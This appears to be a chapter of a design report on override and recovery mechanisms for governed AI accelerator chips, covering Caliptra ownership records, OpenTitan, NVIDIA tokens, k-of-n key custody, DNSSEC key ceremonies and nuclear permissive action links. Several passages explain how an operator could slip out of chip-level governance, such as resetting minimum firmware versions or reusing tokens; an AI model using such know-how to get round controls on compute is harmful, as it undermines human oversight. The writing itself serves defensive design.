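An uninitialised chip accepts the first owner key it receives. Hillier and Zhang chose this "trust on first use" approach to spare manufacturers and owners the work of authorising every transfer. They accept the risk that the wrong person supplies the first key, and rely on attestation and recovery to deal with it.

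### How the chip remembers its owner

Caliptra stores the owner's keys in a small record in ordinary flash memory, which an attacker may be able to rewrite. As CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer* explains, the chip seals the record with a secret key:

Kₙ = KDF(S, n)

S is a secret unique to the chip, n is the number of fuses the chip has burnt, and KDF is a one-way function that derives keys from secrets. Locking or unlocking the chip burns one fuse. The chip has a lasting owner if and only if n is odd.

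Suppose a new chip has n = 0. The first owner locks it, which raises n to 1, and the chip seals the record with K₁. That owner later unlocks the chip (n = 2) and sells it, and the buyer locks it again (n = 3). If the first owner puts the old record back, the chip checks it with K₃ and rejects it. A record copied from another chip also fails, because that chip has a different S.

A governed accelerator could protect its list of approvers in the same way. The method suits data that rarely changes, because fuses run out. CHIPS Alliance's *Integrator's Guide* gives a default of 256 fuse bits, enough for 128 cycles of locking and unlocking, and recommends at least 64. A set of 256 fuses lasts 21 years at one change a month, but less than nine months at one a day.

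Once its fuses are used up, a Caliptra chip can have only a volatile owner. This would be dangerous for a governed chip, because cutting the power would erase whatever the fuses had protected. A governed chip should instead keep its last approver list permanently.

### Two ways to recover

The recovery process in Caliptra's ROM starts when the fuses show that the chip has an owner but the record is missing or fails its check. If the chip keeps two copies, both must be bad. The ROM then waits for the BMC to send one of two commands.

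DOT_RECOVERY restores a backup:

1. The BMC sends a backup copy of the record.
2. The chip derives Kₙ from its present fuse count and checks the seal.
3. If the seal is valid, the chip writes the backup to flash and restarts.
4. The owner's keys are back in place, and the fuse count has not changed.

The command needs no signature because the seal already proves that the record belongs to this chip in its present state. It fails if the backup is damaged or older than the last fuse burn. This is a good model for a governed chip because restoring the record can't add permission. An operator who deliberately destroys the record and restores it has the same permissions as before.

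DOT_OVERRIDE is for a chip with no usable backup:

1. The BMC sends the vendor's two public keys, one for each of Caliptra's signature algorithms, and asks for a challenge.
2. The ROM hashes the keys and compares the result with a value in the fuses.
3. If they match, the chip generates a random 48-byte challenge.
4. The vendor's two private keys sign the challenge.
5. The ROM checks the public keys again, in case somebody has substituted others since step 2, and verifies both signatures.
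6. The chip burns a fuse, which makes n even, and writes an empty record.
7. The chip restarts in the uninitialised state, without the owner's keys.

The burnt fuse makes the change permanent, so the chip will reject the lost backup if the owner later finds it. The vendor's signature covers only the challenge, which is enough because the command can do only one thing. If a governed chip's override could have different effects, the signature would need to cover more than the challenge.

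CHIPS Alliance's command summary also lists DOT_RECOVERY_REQUEST, which writes a new record and leaves the chip locked without burning a fuse. According to the summary, the chip authenticates this command by checking for a match with the hash of the vendor's public keys. Public keys are not secret, so a governed chip should also require a signature before it runs such a command.

An ordinary change of ownership can make recovery necessary. When signed firmware sends the ROM a request to unlock a chip, the ROM writes the new record before it burns the fuse. According to CHIPS Alliance's *MCU Firmware Format*, a power cut between the two steps leaves a record that the chip cannot verify. CHIPS Alliance suggests keeping backups of both the current and the next record. The operator of a governed chip could cause this failure on purpose, but would gain nothing by restoring the backup.

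### What a governed chip would have to change

Caliptra's documented recovery process would not help with many lockdowns, because a chip locked by a wrong rule or an expired licence still has an intact ownership record. Hillier and Zhang's broader specification lets the vendor override an intact lock when the owner can't undo a mistake. A governed chip should likewise accept an override request during any lockdown. An operator can damage a record, so limiting requests to chips with damaged records would add little security, and the protection has to come from the signature.

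**Clearing ownership.** Whether an override removes the governance rules depends on where they are. Rules in firmware that the manufacturer must sign remain, because the chip still requires the manufacturer's signature. But if the authority were the owner in DOT and enforced its rules through the owner's signature, an override would clear the authority's keys, and the operator, who has the chip, could install new ones before anyone else. The authority's signature should therefore be separate from the owner's. Hillier and Zhang mention a third layer of signatures, for a data centre's tenants, but leave it outside their specification.

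**Minimum versions.** DOT treats the minimum firmware version as the owner's property and resets it to the manufacturer's baseline when ownership changes. On a governed chip, this reset would be a serious vulnerability. If the baseline is version 3 and the authority requires version 8, a chip that changes owners will again accept versions 3 to 7, with all their known flaws. The operator could trigger the reset without an override, by releasing the chip with their own lock key and claiming it again.

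The chip should keep two minimums and run firmware version v only if

v ≥ max(v_owner, v_authority).

A change of ownership can reset v_owner, but nothing, not even an override, should lower v_authority. If version 8 turns out to be faulty, the authority can re-sign the old code as version 9.

Hillier and Zhang allow manufacturers to let an owner turn off the vendor override when installing a lock key. They warn that an owner who does this may have to pay for devices that nobody can unlock. On Caliptra, the manufacturer can also permanently disable the override by leaving the vendor key's fuses blank.

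Some operators of governed chips would want the option to turn off the override, for fear that somebody might misuse the key against them. If an override can only bring a chip back under its rules, turning it off doesn't help anyone escape them, so a designer could allow it. The operator then takes on a greater risk of stranding, and attestation should show that the override is off. The authority will need to hold operators to this choice, because an operator with many stranded chips will ask for an exception.

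In Caliptra's reference version, the BMC holds the vendor's private keys. The same setup on a governed accelerator would give the operator the override key, so the BMC should only carry the challenge to the authority's signing service and bring back the answer.

The reference design also has room for only one vendor recovery key, so nobody can replace a stolen key on existing chips. CHIPS Alliance advises anyone who needs to change the key to add more slots and a way to revoke old keys, and a governed chip needs both. CHIPS Alliance also notes that one key pair could serve for ownership, debugging and recovery, though it does not recommend this. With a shared key, someone who stole the debugging key could also override the authority's rules.

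**Physical attacks.** Hillier and Zhang leave physical attacks out of scope, and CHIPS Alliance assumes that the fuses are physically secure. Neither choice is safe for a governed chip, so the attack tests recommended earlier for recovery mode should also cover the override circuitry.

### OpenTitan's recovery key

OpenTitan, another open-source root of trust, keeps two copies of the owner's configuration. If one is bad, code in *ownership.c* automatically replaces it with the good one. If both are bad, the chip enters a recovery state and waits for a command signed with a key that belongs to the chip's maker.

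OpenTitan's *ownership_unlock.c* checks that the unlock command names the right chip and includes a random number that the chip has stored. After a successful command, the chip generates a new number, so the same command can't work twice. The stored number survives a restart, so an interrupted attempt can be retried.

The maker can open the chip to any new owner or name the only owner it will accept. DOT_OVERRIDE leaves a period when anyone can claim the chip, and naming the next owner prevents this. On a governed chip, the equivalent override would name the exact rules or approvers the chip must accept next.

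OpenTitan's specification and code differ on whether the maker can unlock a chip that is locked to an owner. The specification, *Ownership Transfer*, states that the maker cannot. But the code accepts the maker's recovery key on such a chip if the owner has chosen the "open" update mode, and according to a comment in the code, developers still need to add a way to control this. The specification and code may come from different stages of development. Even so, anyone auditing an override should read both the specification and the code that will go into the chip.

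Owners can also limit their own unlock key. In OpenTitan's "self" mode, the key can authorise a new configuration for the same owner but cannot transfer the chip to anyone else. A governed chip could restrict its override key in the same way, so that the key can repair the chip but never release it from the authority's control.

OpenTitan has a more drastic command for laboratory repairs, which requires a token unique to the chip. It erases the owner's data and turns on full debugging, and the chip can never return to normal production use. OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle* explains why production chips have no temporary debugging mode. Such a mode would need a fresh challenge and limits on time and restarts, and even then an outsider could take over the chip without its processor detecting it. For the same reason, a governed chip should not offer debugging access as a form of recovery.

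### NVIDIA's passwords and tokens

NVIDIA's network adapters have a simpler kind of key. NVIDIA's *Secure Host* describes a feature that stops software on the server from changing the adapter's firmware or permanent settings. An administrator sets a 64-bit key and enters the same key to regain access.

If the administrator loses the key, NVIDIA's tools can't recover it. Someone has to fit a jumper that makes the card start as if its flash memory were absent, then restart the machine and write the firmware again. After that, they remove the jumper, restart once more and set a new key.

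This design is reasonable for keeping malware out of a network card, but it would not work for governance, because the operator could fit the jumper without having the key. A reusable key is also no longer secret from the operator once someone has used it on the operator's machine.

NVIDIA's signed tokens for its network devices are a better model. Support staff use them to unlock debugging functions. An administrator generates a request, a dedicated server signs it, and the administrator applies the result to the device. According to NVIDIA's *Generating Firmware Secure and NV LifeCycle Configurations Files*, each token is tied to listed network addresses or a unique device number, and some types also answer a challenge.

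Outsiders can see when a token is in use. The attestation data in NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements* shows whether a token is active and whether anyone has applied one since the last reset. NVIDIA's published reference values have both indicators off, so a device with either one on fails the comparison. A governed chip should also report a permanent count of overrides, because an operator could otherwise use an override and then reset the chip to clear the second indicator.

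NVIDIA's *Operational Security Requirements* tells the operator of a GB200 compute tray to remove a debug token after it is used and to reset the stored data of the BMC, the board's controller and the CPUs. The operator of a governed chip may prefer to leave the token in place, so the chip has to end the override itself. Resetting the storage must not erase the record of what happened.

### Setting the limits

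**One chip or the whole fleet.** A message that works on every chip would be convenient after a bad update, but anyone with a copy could use it everywhere. The authority can instead make one decision about a fleet and sign a separate message for each chip, which is practical even for 9,000 chips. A Caliptra override takes about 7.4 kilobytes, according to CHIPS Alliance, so 9,000 come to roughly 67 megabytes. NVIDIA's *mlxtokengenerator* can already generate requests for all the suitable devices a server can find, and a companion tool matches the signed tokens to the right devices.

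**Fresh challenge or reusable token.** DOT lets an owner choose what their lock key must sign to unlock a chip:

- A fixed value gives a signature that can unlock every chip with the same lock key and value, again and again.
- A number unique to the chip gives a signature that works only on that chip, but can work there more than once.
- A random challenge gives a signature that works once.

The vendor override always uses a random challenge, and a governed chip should too. But a site without a network connection then has to send its challenges out by courier and wait for the answers. The authority could instead leave a few prepared messages at the site, each valid only for one chip and one value of its override counter. Because the operator could use these at any time, they should do no more than put a chip into diagnostic mode.

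A calendar date is a poor way to set when an override message expires, because the chip's clock may be what has failed. If the limit counts powered-on hours instead, an operator can switch the chip off and save the message for years. A simple solution is to hold the challenge in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off, and to discard it after 72 hours in any case. No message then remains usable for more than three days, as long as the operator can't slow the chip's timer. The drawback is that an honest operator has to request a new message after a power cut. OpenTitan's stored number avoids this but has no expiry of its own.

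The chip should count each override in one-way fuses and burn the fuse before the override takes effect. If the override took effect first, an operator could cut the power before the fuse burned and get an uncounted override. Burning the fuse first means that an accidental power cut occasionally wastes one, so the chip needs some spares. A lifetime limit of perhaps 16 overrides would leave room for several bad incidents. After reaching the limit, the chip would still accept ordinary licences and updates.

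**Repairing or removing governance.** The chip should have no command that turns its rules off. If a treaty ends or a regulator relaxes its requirements, the authority can sign a permissive set of rules as an ordinary update and replace those rules later. The override then only has to restore the chip's ability to accept ordinary updates, and the authority can decide separately what the repaired chip may do.

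### A narrow override message

In the case of the mistyped keys, suppose chip 4417 still stores the previous rule set, number 11, whose list of approvers is correct. The override only needs to let the chip accept one update under the old list. Its message could have these fields:

| Field | Value in this case | What someone with a stolen copy cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Accept one update under an earlier approver list | Use the signature for anything else, such as approving firmware |
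| Chip | 4417 | Use the message on the other 8,999 chips |
| Challenge | The random number chip 4417 has just issued | Use it twice, or after the challenge expires |
| Override number | 3 | Use it again if a fault makes the chip repeat a challenge |
| Present rules | Hash of rule set 12 | Use it after the authority has repaired the chip |
| Approver list | Hash of the list in rule set 11 | Choose different approvers |
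| Minimum firmware | Version 8 | Bring back older firmware |
| Permission | Diagnostic mode only | Run any work |
| Duration | Seven days of powered-on time | Keep the old list in force indefinitely |
| Key number | Override key 2 | Use it on a chip that has revoked key 2 |
| Signatures | Cover every field above | Change any of the fields |

After the chip accepts the message, the authority sends rule set 13 with signatures from at least six of the seven approvers. The chip checks the signatures against the old list, installs the new rules and leaves diagnostic mode if it has a valid licence.

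The designer should assume that the operator will copy the message, since it passes through the operator's BMC. The operator gains only one chip that does no work while it waits for an update that six parties must sign. But a reusable token that turned off the rules on all 9,000 chips could give the operator about 13 million chip-days of unrestricted computing over four years.

The old list could be dangerous if the authority had changed it because someone stole one of the seven keys. The chip should therefore keep revoked keys in the record that never reverts to an earlier value, and refuse them whichever list it is using.

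These fields offer no protection if someone steals the private override key, because the thief can fill them in as they like. The chip itself has to enforce some limits, whatever the message contains. It should accept only approver lists that it has used before, never lower the minimum version, stay in diagnostic mode, and stop after the sixteenth override. The thief would still need six approvers' signatures to change the rules.

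Because of the same limits, this override can't help if two approvers lose their private keys, since only five valid signatures would remain under either list. Recovering from that loss requires an override that can name new approvers, but a thief with its key could name accomplices and take control of any chip they could reach. If the designer includes such a command, it needs its own key and much stricter approval. If the designer leaves it out, the loss of two keys could eventually strand the whole fleet.

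## Who holds the override key and how its use is approved

Anyone with the private override key can write new override messages, so the designer has to decide who will keep it. Cryptography cannot force the keyholder to sign, so if the keyholder refuses or doesn't answer a lawful operator's request, the chips stay locked.

### Possible custodians

The chipmaker is the obvious choice to hold the override key because it already signs the firmware and its engineers can tell a faulty chip from one that is rightly locked. But the operators asking for overrides are also its largest customers, so refusing them is awkward. The company must also obey its home government, and it may go out of business while its chips are still running.

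A government has no sales to lose and can punish misuse, so it is a suitable keyholder for domestic regulation. Foreign operators will find a government keyholder much harder to accept. A narrow override cannot switch a chip off, but if a bad update locks the chips in a rival country's data centres, the government can achieve much the same result by refusing every request to unlock them.

The operator could approve an override within minutes, but it could also unlock any chip it wanted, so it must not hold the key alone. It could be an extra signer, so that nobody can override its chips without its consent. Its signature should then be needed in addition to the required number of signatures from others.

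The last option is to divide the power among several keyholders. Aarne and Petrie consider this for treaty rules and would give keys to a few major states or blocs. Smaller states could share a key, and some large companies might have enough leverage to negotiate a vote.

How many parties must sign depends on whether their signatures license a chip to operate or override its lockdown. For operating licences, Aarne and Petrie mention a rule under which any one of several major states could sign, so a chip would stop only if all of them refused. That protects operators from an unfair shutdown. For overrides, the same rule would let each state release its own companies' chips. But if every key holder had to sign, any one of them could block an override.

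### Approval by k of n holders

In FlexHEG, rule updates need k-of-n approval, meaning that at least k of n named parties must sign. The pseudocode that Petrie and Aarne give for updates would also work for overrides. The chip stores the n public keys and the number k, and computes a hash of the message. It then checks the attached signatures, ignoring any from a signer who is not on the list or has already been counted, so that one holder cannot reach k by signing repeatedly. It accepts the message when it reaches k valid signatures.

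In this scheme each holder has a complete key. An alternative is *secret sharing*, which splits one key into pieces. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* explains it with geometry. The secret is a point, and the designer draws a random line through it and gives each holder another point on that line. Any two holders can reconstruct the line and find the secret, but one holder alone cannot. However, the machine that combines the pieces briefly has the whole key. Separate signatures avoid this and also show who approved the override, but they make the message longer.

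The threshold can vary with the request. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for a change to the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting a setting within a fixed range. Similarly, an override that only puts a chip into diagnostic mode could need three of five signatures, and one that names new approvers could need four.

The override holders should not be the same group as the approvers of ordinary rules, because one purpose of an override is to break a deadlock among those approvers. If the same people keep both sets of keys in the same safes, whatever stops them from signing a rule will probably stop them from using the override too.

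Joint approval can fail in two ways. If each holder's key has a probability p of being compromised, and the holders are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least k keys is

P(theft) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from k to n.

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i holders out of n. If each holder has a probability q of being unavailable when needed, the override fails when at least n − k + 1 of them are missing:

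P(blocked) = Σ C(n, i) qⁱ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from n − k + 1 to n.

Nobody has measured these rates for governance keys, so the 2% chance of compromise and 5% chance of absence below are only illustrations.

| Rule | Thief has enough keys | Too few holders available |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 2% | 5% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.12% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0008% | 14% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.38% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.12% |
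| 4 of 5 | 0.00008% | 2.3% |

For three of five, the largest term in the theft calculation is 10 × 0.02³ × 0.98², the chance that exactly three keys are compromised. Three of five is far better than a single holder for both theft and blocked overrides. Requiring four keys instead of three makes theft about 100 times less likely but a blocked override about 20 times more likely. With only two keys required, overrides are almost never blocked, but theft is about 50 times more likely than with three.

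An absent holder usually comes back, so a blocked override may mean only a few days' delay, unless the holder has lost the key for good. A stolen key, however, remains a risk until it is replaced, and its owner may not know it was stolen. If the 2% is an annual risk and nobody replaces the keys for five years, each key's chance of compromise rises to about 9.6%, and the chance that a thief has three of the five rises to about 0.76%, nearly 100 times the one-year figure.

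### When one event reaches several holders

All these figures depend on the holders failing independently, which they rarely do. Suppose all five use the same model of signing device, and there is a 0.1% chance that a flaw in it exposes every key. The risk of theft when three of five signatures are required then rises from 0.008% to about 0.108%. Requiring a fourth signature would barely reduce that risk, because the shared flaw alone accounts for 0.1%. Buying devices from different makers would help far more.

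Jurisdiction is another shared weakness. If three of the five holders live in one country, a single court order could force an override. When an override requires k of n keys, a bloc can approve it alone with k keys and block it with n − k + 1. (Aarne and Petrie give the blocking number as n − k, which is one too few.) With three of five, both numbers are three, so no country should have more than two keys.

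A government with power over even two of the five key holders has a lot of influence. If it seizes both keys, it needs only one more to use the override, and the chance that at least one of the other three is compromised is about 6%. If it forbids both holders from signing, the other three must all be available, and there is a 14% chance that at least one is not.

A state or criminal group may threaten several key holders at once, even if they are in different countries. Publishing the holders' names lets outsiders check that they are independent, but it also shows attackers whom to threaten. Institutions with internal approval rules are probably safer holders than individuals.

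People can also fail together because each relies on the others. Anderson describes how, in 2007, staff at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six live nuclear warheads onto an aircraft, which flew them to Louisiana. Five separate checks should have caught the mistake. If the checks were independent and each missed one error in ten, all five would miss the same error only once in 100,000. But staff skipped the checks or did them carelessly, and the warheads were missing for 36 hours.

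An override holder who sees two signatures already on a request may well add a third without reading it. Each holder should check the chip's attestation and the operator's fault report on their own equipment, and decide before learning what the others decided.

### A leaked key and a lost one

In the PKfail case, a key leaked through a supply chain. A computer's *platform key* controls who may change its secure boot settings. The firmware supplier AMI gave manufacturers test keys for development and expected them to install their own before sale, but some never did. Binarly's *PKFail* (July 2024) reports that hundreds of products used a test key from AMI and that the private half of one such key had leaked. Anyone who had it could bypass secure boot on the machines that trusted the key. According to TechSpot, the key had been on the public code-sharing site GitHub since 2022.

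Many of the test keys were labelled "DO NOT TRUST", but according to CERT/CC's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024), no automatic check kept them out of finished products. Phoenix Technologies, another firmware supplier, told CERT/CC that every independent firmware vendor has had a customer who failed to replace test keys.

A k-of-n rule would not have prevented this, because the manufacturers had installed the wrong public keys. For a governed accelerator, the authority should read the stored public keys from a random sample of finished chips and compare them with the real holders' keys, because reviewing the design files would not show that a factory had used the wrong ones.

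The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) used an online voting system called Helios for its 2025 election and gave three trustees one part each of the key that decrypts the result. Decryption required all three parts, to prevent any two trustees from colluding. *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025) reproduces the association's announcement that one trustee had irretrievably lost his private key, so nobody could read the result. According to heise online's *WTF*, the cryptographers had considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out.

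The association announced a new election on 21 November 2025. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) reports that the association also changed the rule to require only two of the three trustees' keys. With the illustrative figures above, this cuts the chance of a blocked result from 14% to 0.7%, but it gives up the original protection against two trustees colluding. One of Schneier's readers proposed requiring three of five keys, which would keep that protection and still work if two keys were lost.

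The IACR could ask its members to vote again, but an authority that loses an override key its chips cannot replace has no equivalent remedy.

### Key ceremonies

The internet's domain name system offers the best public record of joint custody. DNSSEC adds signatures that let a computer check that the address it receives for a name is genuine. All these signatures depend on one root key. IANA, an arm of the non-profit ICANN, uses this key about four times a year in a *key ceremony*, a scripted and filmed procedure with witnesses.

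RIPE NCC (2020) describes how the root key is physically protected. The key is inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs data without revealing the key. The module sits in one safe, and the smart cards that activate it sit in deposit boxes in another. Volunteers from around the world, called trusted community representatives, keep the keys to the boxes, and at least three of them must attend. Different people open the room and the module's safe, so the representatives cannot reach the module on their own, and the staff should not be able to activate it without the representatives.

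Before signing anything, the participants check that the equipment has stayed in storage, that nobody has altered it and that every use was recorded. They also compare the serial numbers on its tamper-evident bags with those recorded at the last ceremony. APNIC's *Cryptography, rituals and transparency* (2021) stresses that the participants must stop if any check fails. After the signing, they reseal everything and publish the recordings.

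Stopping is safe only if there is time to try again. On 11 February 2020, the day before the 40th ceremony, staff in California were replacing a lock on one of the safes when the lock failed. It accepted the combination, but the bolt did not move. Davies, who runs IANA's services, recounts in *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity* that drilling the safe open took about 20 hours over two days, partly because the drilling set off the lock's defences. Davies (2020) announced on 15 February that the safe was open and the ceremony would start around midnight UTC. This was the first delay in ten years, according to The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020).

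The lock stopped the ceremony even though the keyholders were willing to sign. DNSSEC kept working, and IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) noted that the ceremony could move to a complete replica site in Virginia if necessary. An authority that holds override keys also needs a second site, and it should count failures of safes, doors and signing devices when it estimates the chance of a blocked override.

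Two months later, the pandemic stopped the keyholders from travelling. The Virginia site had seven representatives, and three had to attend each ceremony. If each had an independent 5% chance of being absent, fewer than three would be available about once in 166,000 ceremonies. Fewer than three were available for the 41st ceremony because travel restrictions affected nearly all of them at once.

ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) ranked four options. The first was to hold the ceremony as planned. The second was to use only representatives based in the United States, with no spare if one fell ill. The third was to have staff in Los Angeles run the ceremony. The last was to suspend signing and ask network operators worldwide to switch off their DNSSEC checks. Without new signatures, those checks would have started to fail in July.

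ICANN chose the third option. Four representatives posted the keys to their deposit boxes to IANA staff in tamper-evident bags and watched the ceremony online. IANA also signed nine months of material instead of the usual three.

When IANA first proposed using absent representatives' credentials, Myasoedov (2020) objected on a technical mailing list that doing so would "shatter confidence" in the model. Davies (2020), in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, replied that confidence also came from public observation and an outside audit. Both had a point, because although the recordings made secret misuse unlikely, one organisation had enough credentials to act alone for a few days.

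The holders of an override key should agree on emergency substitutes in advance. Each substitute should come from a different organisation and act for only one holder. The chip's own limits on overrides matter most in a crisis, when holders are most likely to relax the rules on custody.

### The always/never problem

Nuclear weapons pose a similar problem with far higher stakes. A weapon must always work when the president orders its use and must never detonate otherwise. According to the US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, insiders call this the "always/never rule". Override holders should likewise always rescue a stranded chip and never help an operator evade the rules.

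A *permissive action link* is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from being armed until someone enters the right code. Like the lock on a governed accelerator, it has to work against whoever has physical possession of the device. In the early 1960s, President Kennedy's science adviser reported that hundreds of American weapons were in allied countries under token guard. Kennedy ordered technical controls on about 7,000 weapons assigned to NATO commands, so that the United States would keep the code even when an ally had the weapon.

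The armed forces, who worried more about whether the weapons would always work when ordered, were slow to adopt the locks. Anderson notes that about half the American warheads in Europe still had simple four-digit locks twenty years later. The nuclear researcher Bruce Blair has claimed that Strategic Air Command kept the authorisation codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977, though others say this was only one of several codes. Data-centre staff who fear being locked out may take similar shortcuts, such as keeping a smart card and its PIN in the same drawer. A reliable official procedure is probably the best defence, because it gives staff less reason to take such shortcuts.

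By the late 1970s, American planners also feared that a surprise attack could kill everyone able to authorise use of the weapons. Their solution was a backup system, activated only in times of tension, that let certain office-holders or commanders act jointly. The planners had to ensure that if a commander died, a deputy would not end up with both halves of a code. Override keys need the same rule, so that a resignation, merger or death does not leave one holder with both halves.

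How many people should have to approve an override depends on whether using the key wrongly or being unable to use it would do more harm. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. All three senior officers had to agree, and one, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. A two-of-three rule might have allowed the launch. The IACR's three-of-three rule led to a much smaller harm, the loss of an election result.

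An override that only opens diagnostic mode does little harm if key holders approve it wrongly, so requiring approval from three of five holders seems strict enough. An override that names new approvers could give the wrong people control of a whole fleet, which justifies a higher threshold even if it delays some legitimate requests.

### Whether an override key is a backdoor

Many security researchers regard any master key as a weakness. The classic statement of this view is *Keys Under Doormats*, a 2015 paper in which Harold Abelson and 14 colleagues, including Anderson and Schneier, opposed proposals to give law enforcement access to encrypted data. They wrote that such access would make systems more complex and so harder to secure, and that the stored keys would become a concentrated target for attackers. They also asked which countries' governments would get access.

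The dispute reached AI chips in 2025. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip for the Chinese market, and asked it to explain the "backdoor" risks. In a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and said American experts had revealed that the technology to locate Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was mature. Fortune (2025) reported Nvidia's reply that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

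A few days later, NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* went further and argued that GPUs should not have such controls at all. It objected to proposals for controls that could disable a chip "without user knowledge and consent". According to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*, NVIDIA's chief security officer cited the Clipper chip as a warning. The US government planned to split the decryption keys for this 1990s encryption chip between two of its own agencies, so both key holders would have answered to the same government.

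The requirements in *flexHEG* (Dalrymple, 2025) would let the authority stop certain computations, but only under openly disclosed policies and with no "secret lever". It could never use the mechanism to read or alter the owner's data, whatever later updates contained. A quorum would approve changes, including changes to the quorum itself, and could permanently rule out certain kinds of future policy.

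This reply answers part of the objection. A narrow, disclosed override gives nobody access to data and cannot lock a working chip, so it differs greatly from the access that Abelson and colleagues opposed. Their arguments about complexity and concentrated targets still apply, as PKfail shows, but joint custody and limits built into the chip reduce the damage a thief can do.

Consent is harder to settle because the operator may never have wanted a governed chip, even if disclosure tells it about the override and a required signature would give it some control. That objection is to the licence, which can stop the chip. Without the override, the licence would remain and the operator would lose a way to recover. An operator also has reason to fear that a narrow override will later be expanded. Aarne and Petrie doubt that engineers can write general limits on unfair future rules, but a permanent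 limit on one command, such as "diagnostic mode only", is much simpler to build and check.

Disclosing an override may not be enough to convince a suspicious government, because it cannot prove that the chip has no other, secret control. A foreign operator is more likely to trust an override if experts from its own country can inspect the design and someone the operator trusts holds one of the keys.

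### Logs, notice and delay

A public log makes secret use harder. Each entry can contain a hash of the previous one:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Each entry in the override log is hashed together with the previous entry's hash, so changing an old entry changes every later hash. Anyone who has kept a recent hash can then detect the change. The log should record the request, the reason, the signers and the result. Operators may not want competitors to read about their breakdowns, so the public entry could hide the chip's identity while auditors see the full record.

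The chip should accept an override only with a signed receipt from the log, because the log is useless if the signers can leave overrides out of it. With this requirement, a thief with three holders' keys would have to leave a public record of the override or steal the log's key as well.

Petrie and Aarne point out that anyone can confirm that somebody signed a message by checking the signature, but proving that they did *not* sign another one probably requires evidence from every device that contains the key. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the signing device could number everything it signs. If the log lists signatures 1 to 17 and a chip has received signature 19, at least one entry is missing. This only works if every copy of the key is in a device that numbers its signatures, so each backup needs its own counter.

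The authority can also compare the log with the chips' override counters. If attestation shows 412 overrides across a fleet and the log lists 410, two are unexplained.

The operator should receive notice of every override request for its chips, through at least two channels and at contacts it chose in advance. Otherwise, an intruder who controls the operator's management network could request an override and hide the reply. Under a treaty, the other parties also need notice, because the operator may be cheating.

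Notice of an override request is useful only if people have time to act on it, so the log could withhold its receipt until the request has been public for 24 hours. With the 72-hour challenge suggested earlier, the holders would still have two days to sign and deliver the override. If 9,000 chips are locked, the delay means losing 9,000 chip-days of use. That is a large loss for an override that opens only diagnostic mode, so the authority might waive the delay for those overrides and keep it for naming new approvers.

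Restrictions may need to take effect much faster. Dalrymple suggests letting authorities update policies perhaps every ten minutes so they can respond to an AI emergency. The designer can allow this and still require a delay before any change that loosens control.

### Replacing a key

Signing a message with a private key does not reveal the key, so an override key remains secure after use, unlike a typed code. Nuclear planners need to change their codes after a crisis in which weapons were authorised but not fired, because more people then know the codes. But holders of a signing key still have to take it out of storage, perhaps in a hurry and with substitutes. They should replace it after any irregular ceremony, whenever a holder leaves, and on a regular schedule. In the earlier example, replacing all five keys every year would cut the five-year risk of theft from 0.76% to about 0.04%.

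A design can make it impossible to replace a key. Some computers remain vulnerable to a years-old leak of the keys for Boot Guard, which checks a machine's first firmware, because the hash that identifies the trusted key is in fuses that nobody can change (Binarly, 2025). The spare key slots and revocation recommended earlier would avoid this problem.

Even a replaceable key can take years to change. *Root KSK Management in 2020* (Davies, 2020) calls changing the DNSSEC root key "uniquely complex", because computers all over the world need the new one. ICANN planned the first change for 11 October 2017, postponed it two weeks beforehand (CircleID, 2017), and made it a year later. Key management in most large systems also falls short of what regulators and incident teams require, including audit trails that nobody can later dispute, according to *Operationalizing Key Management for Regulatory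 Compliance and Emergency Response* (Srinivasan, 2026).

Davies has raised the idea of a standby key, which computers would be set up to trust before anyone needed it. Its keepers would have to store it away from the main key so that one disaster could not destroy both. For a governed accelerator, a second set of five holders could fill this role, using different devices and sites from the first. The chip would accept the standby set's approval only for replacing the first set, and only after a long public delay.

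A chip that has been switched off for three years only has a record of who held the override keys three years ago. The authority can keep a chain of signed replacements, in which each set of holders approves the next, and the chip can follow this chain when it is switched back on. But somebody who has stolen enough of the old keys could give the chip a false chain, and it could not detect the forgery. The chip should therefore stay in diagnostic mode until it receives a current licence, signed with separate keys, that names the right set of holders.

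## How many recovery paths a chip can have

Firmware fallback, a recovery mode in the boot ROM and an override key each give a locked chip another chance to return to service, but also give a dishonest operator another mechanism to attack. Nobody has measured either effect on a governed accelerator, but a simple model can show how they trade off. The model's probabilities and attack costs are illustrative, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

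Here, a recovery path is a separate check with its own rule for what the chip accepts. If the BMC and a service port carry the same signed image to the same check, they are two delivery routes for one path.

### The chances of defeat and stranding

Let aᵢ be the chance that an operator finds a usable weakness in path i at some point in the chip's working life. One weakness is enough for defeat. If the weaknesses are independent,

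P(defeat) = 1 − Π(1 − aᵢ),

where Π means multiplying together the terms for all the paths.

Let fᵢ be the chance that path i fails when somebody uses it to restore a locked chip. Let c be the chance of a common-cause failure that blocks every path at once. After a lockdown,

P(stranding) = c + (1 − c) × Π fᵢ.

A chip can be stranded only after a lockdown. An operator who has found a weakness can cause a lockdown on purpose, so defeat doesn't require an accidental one.

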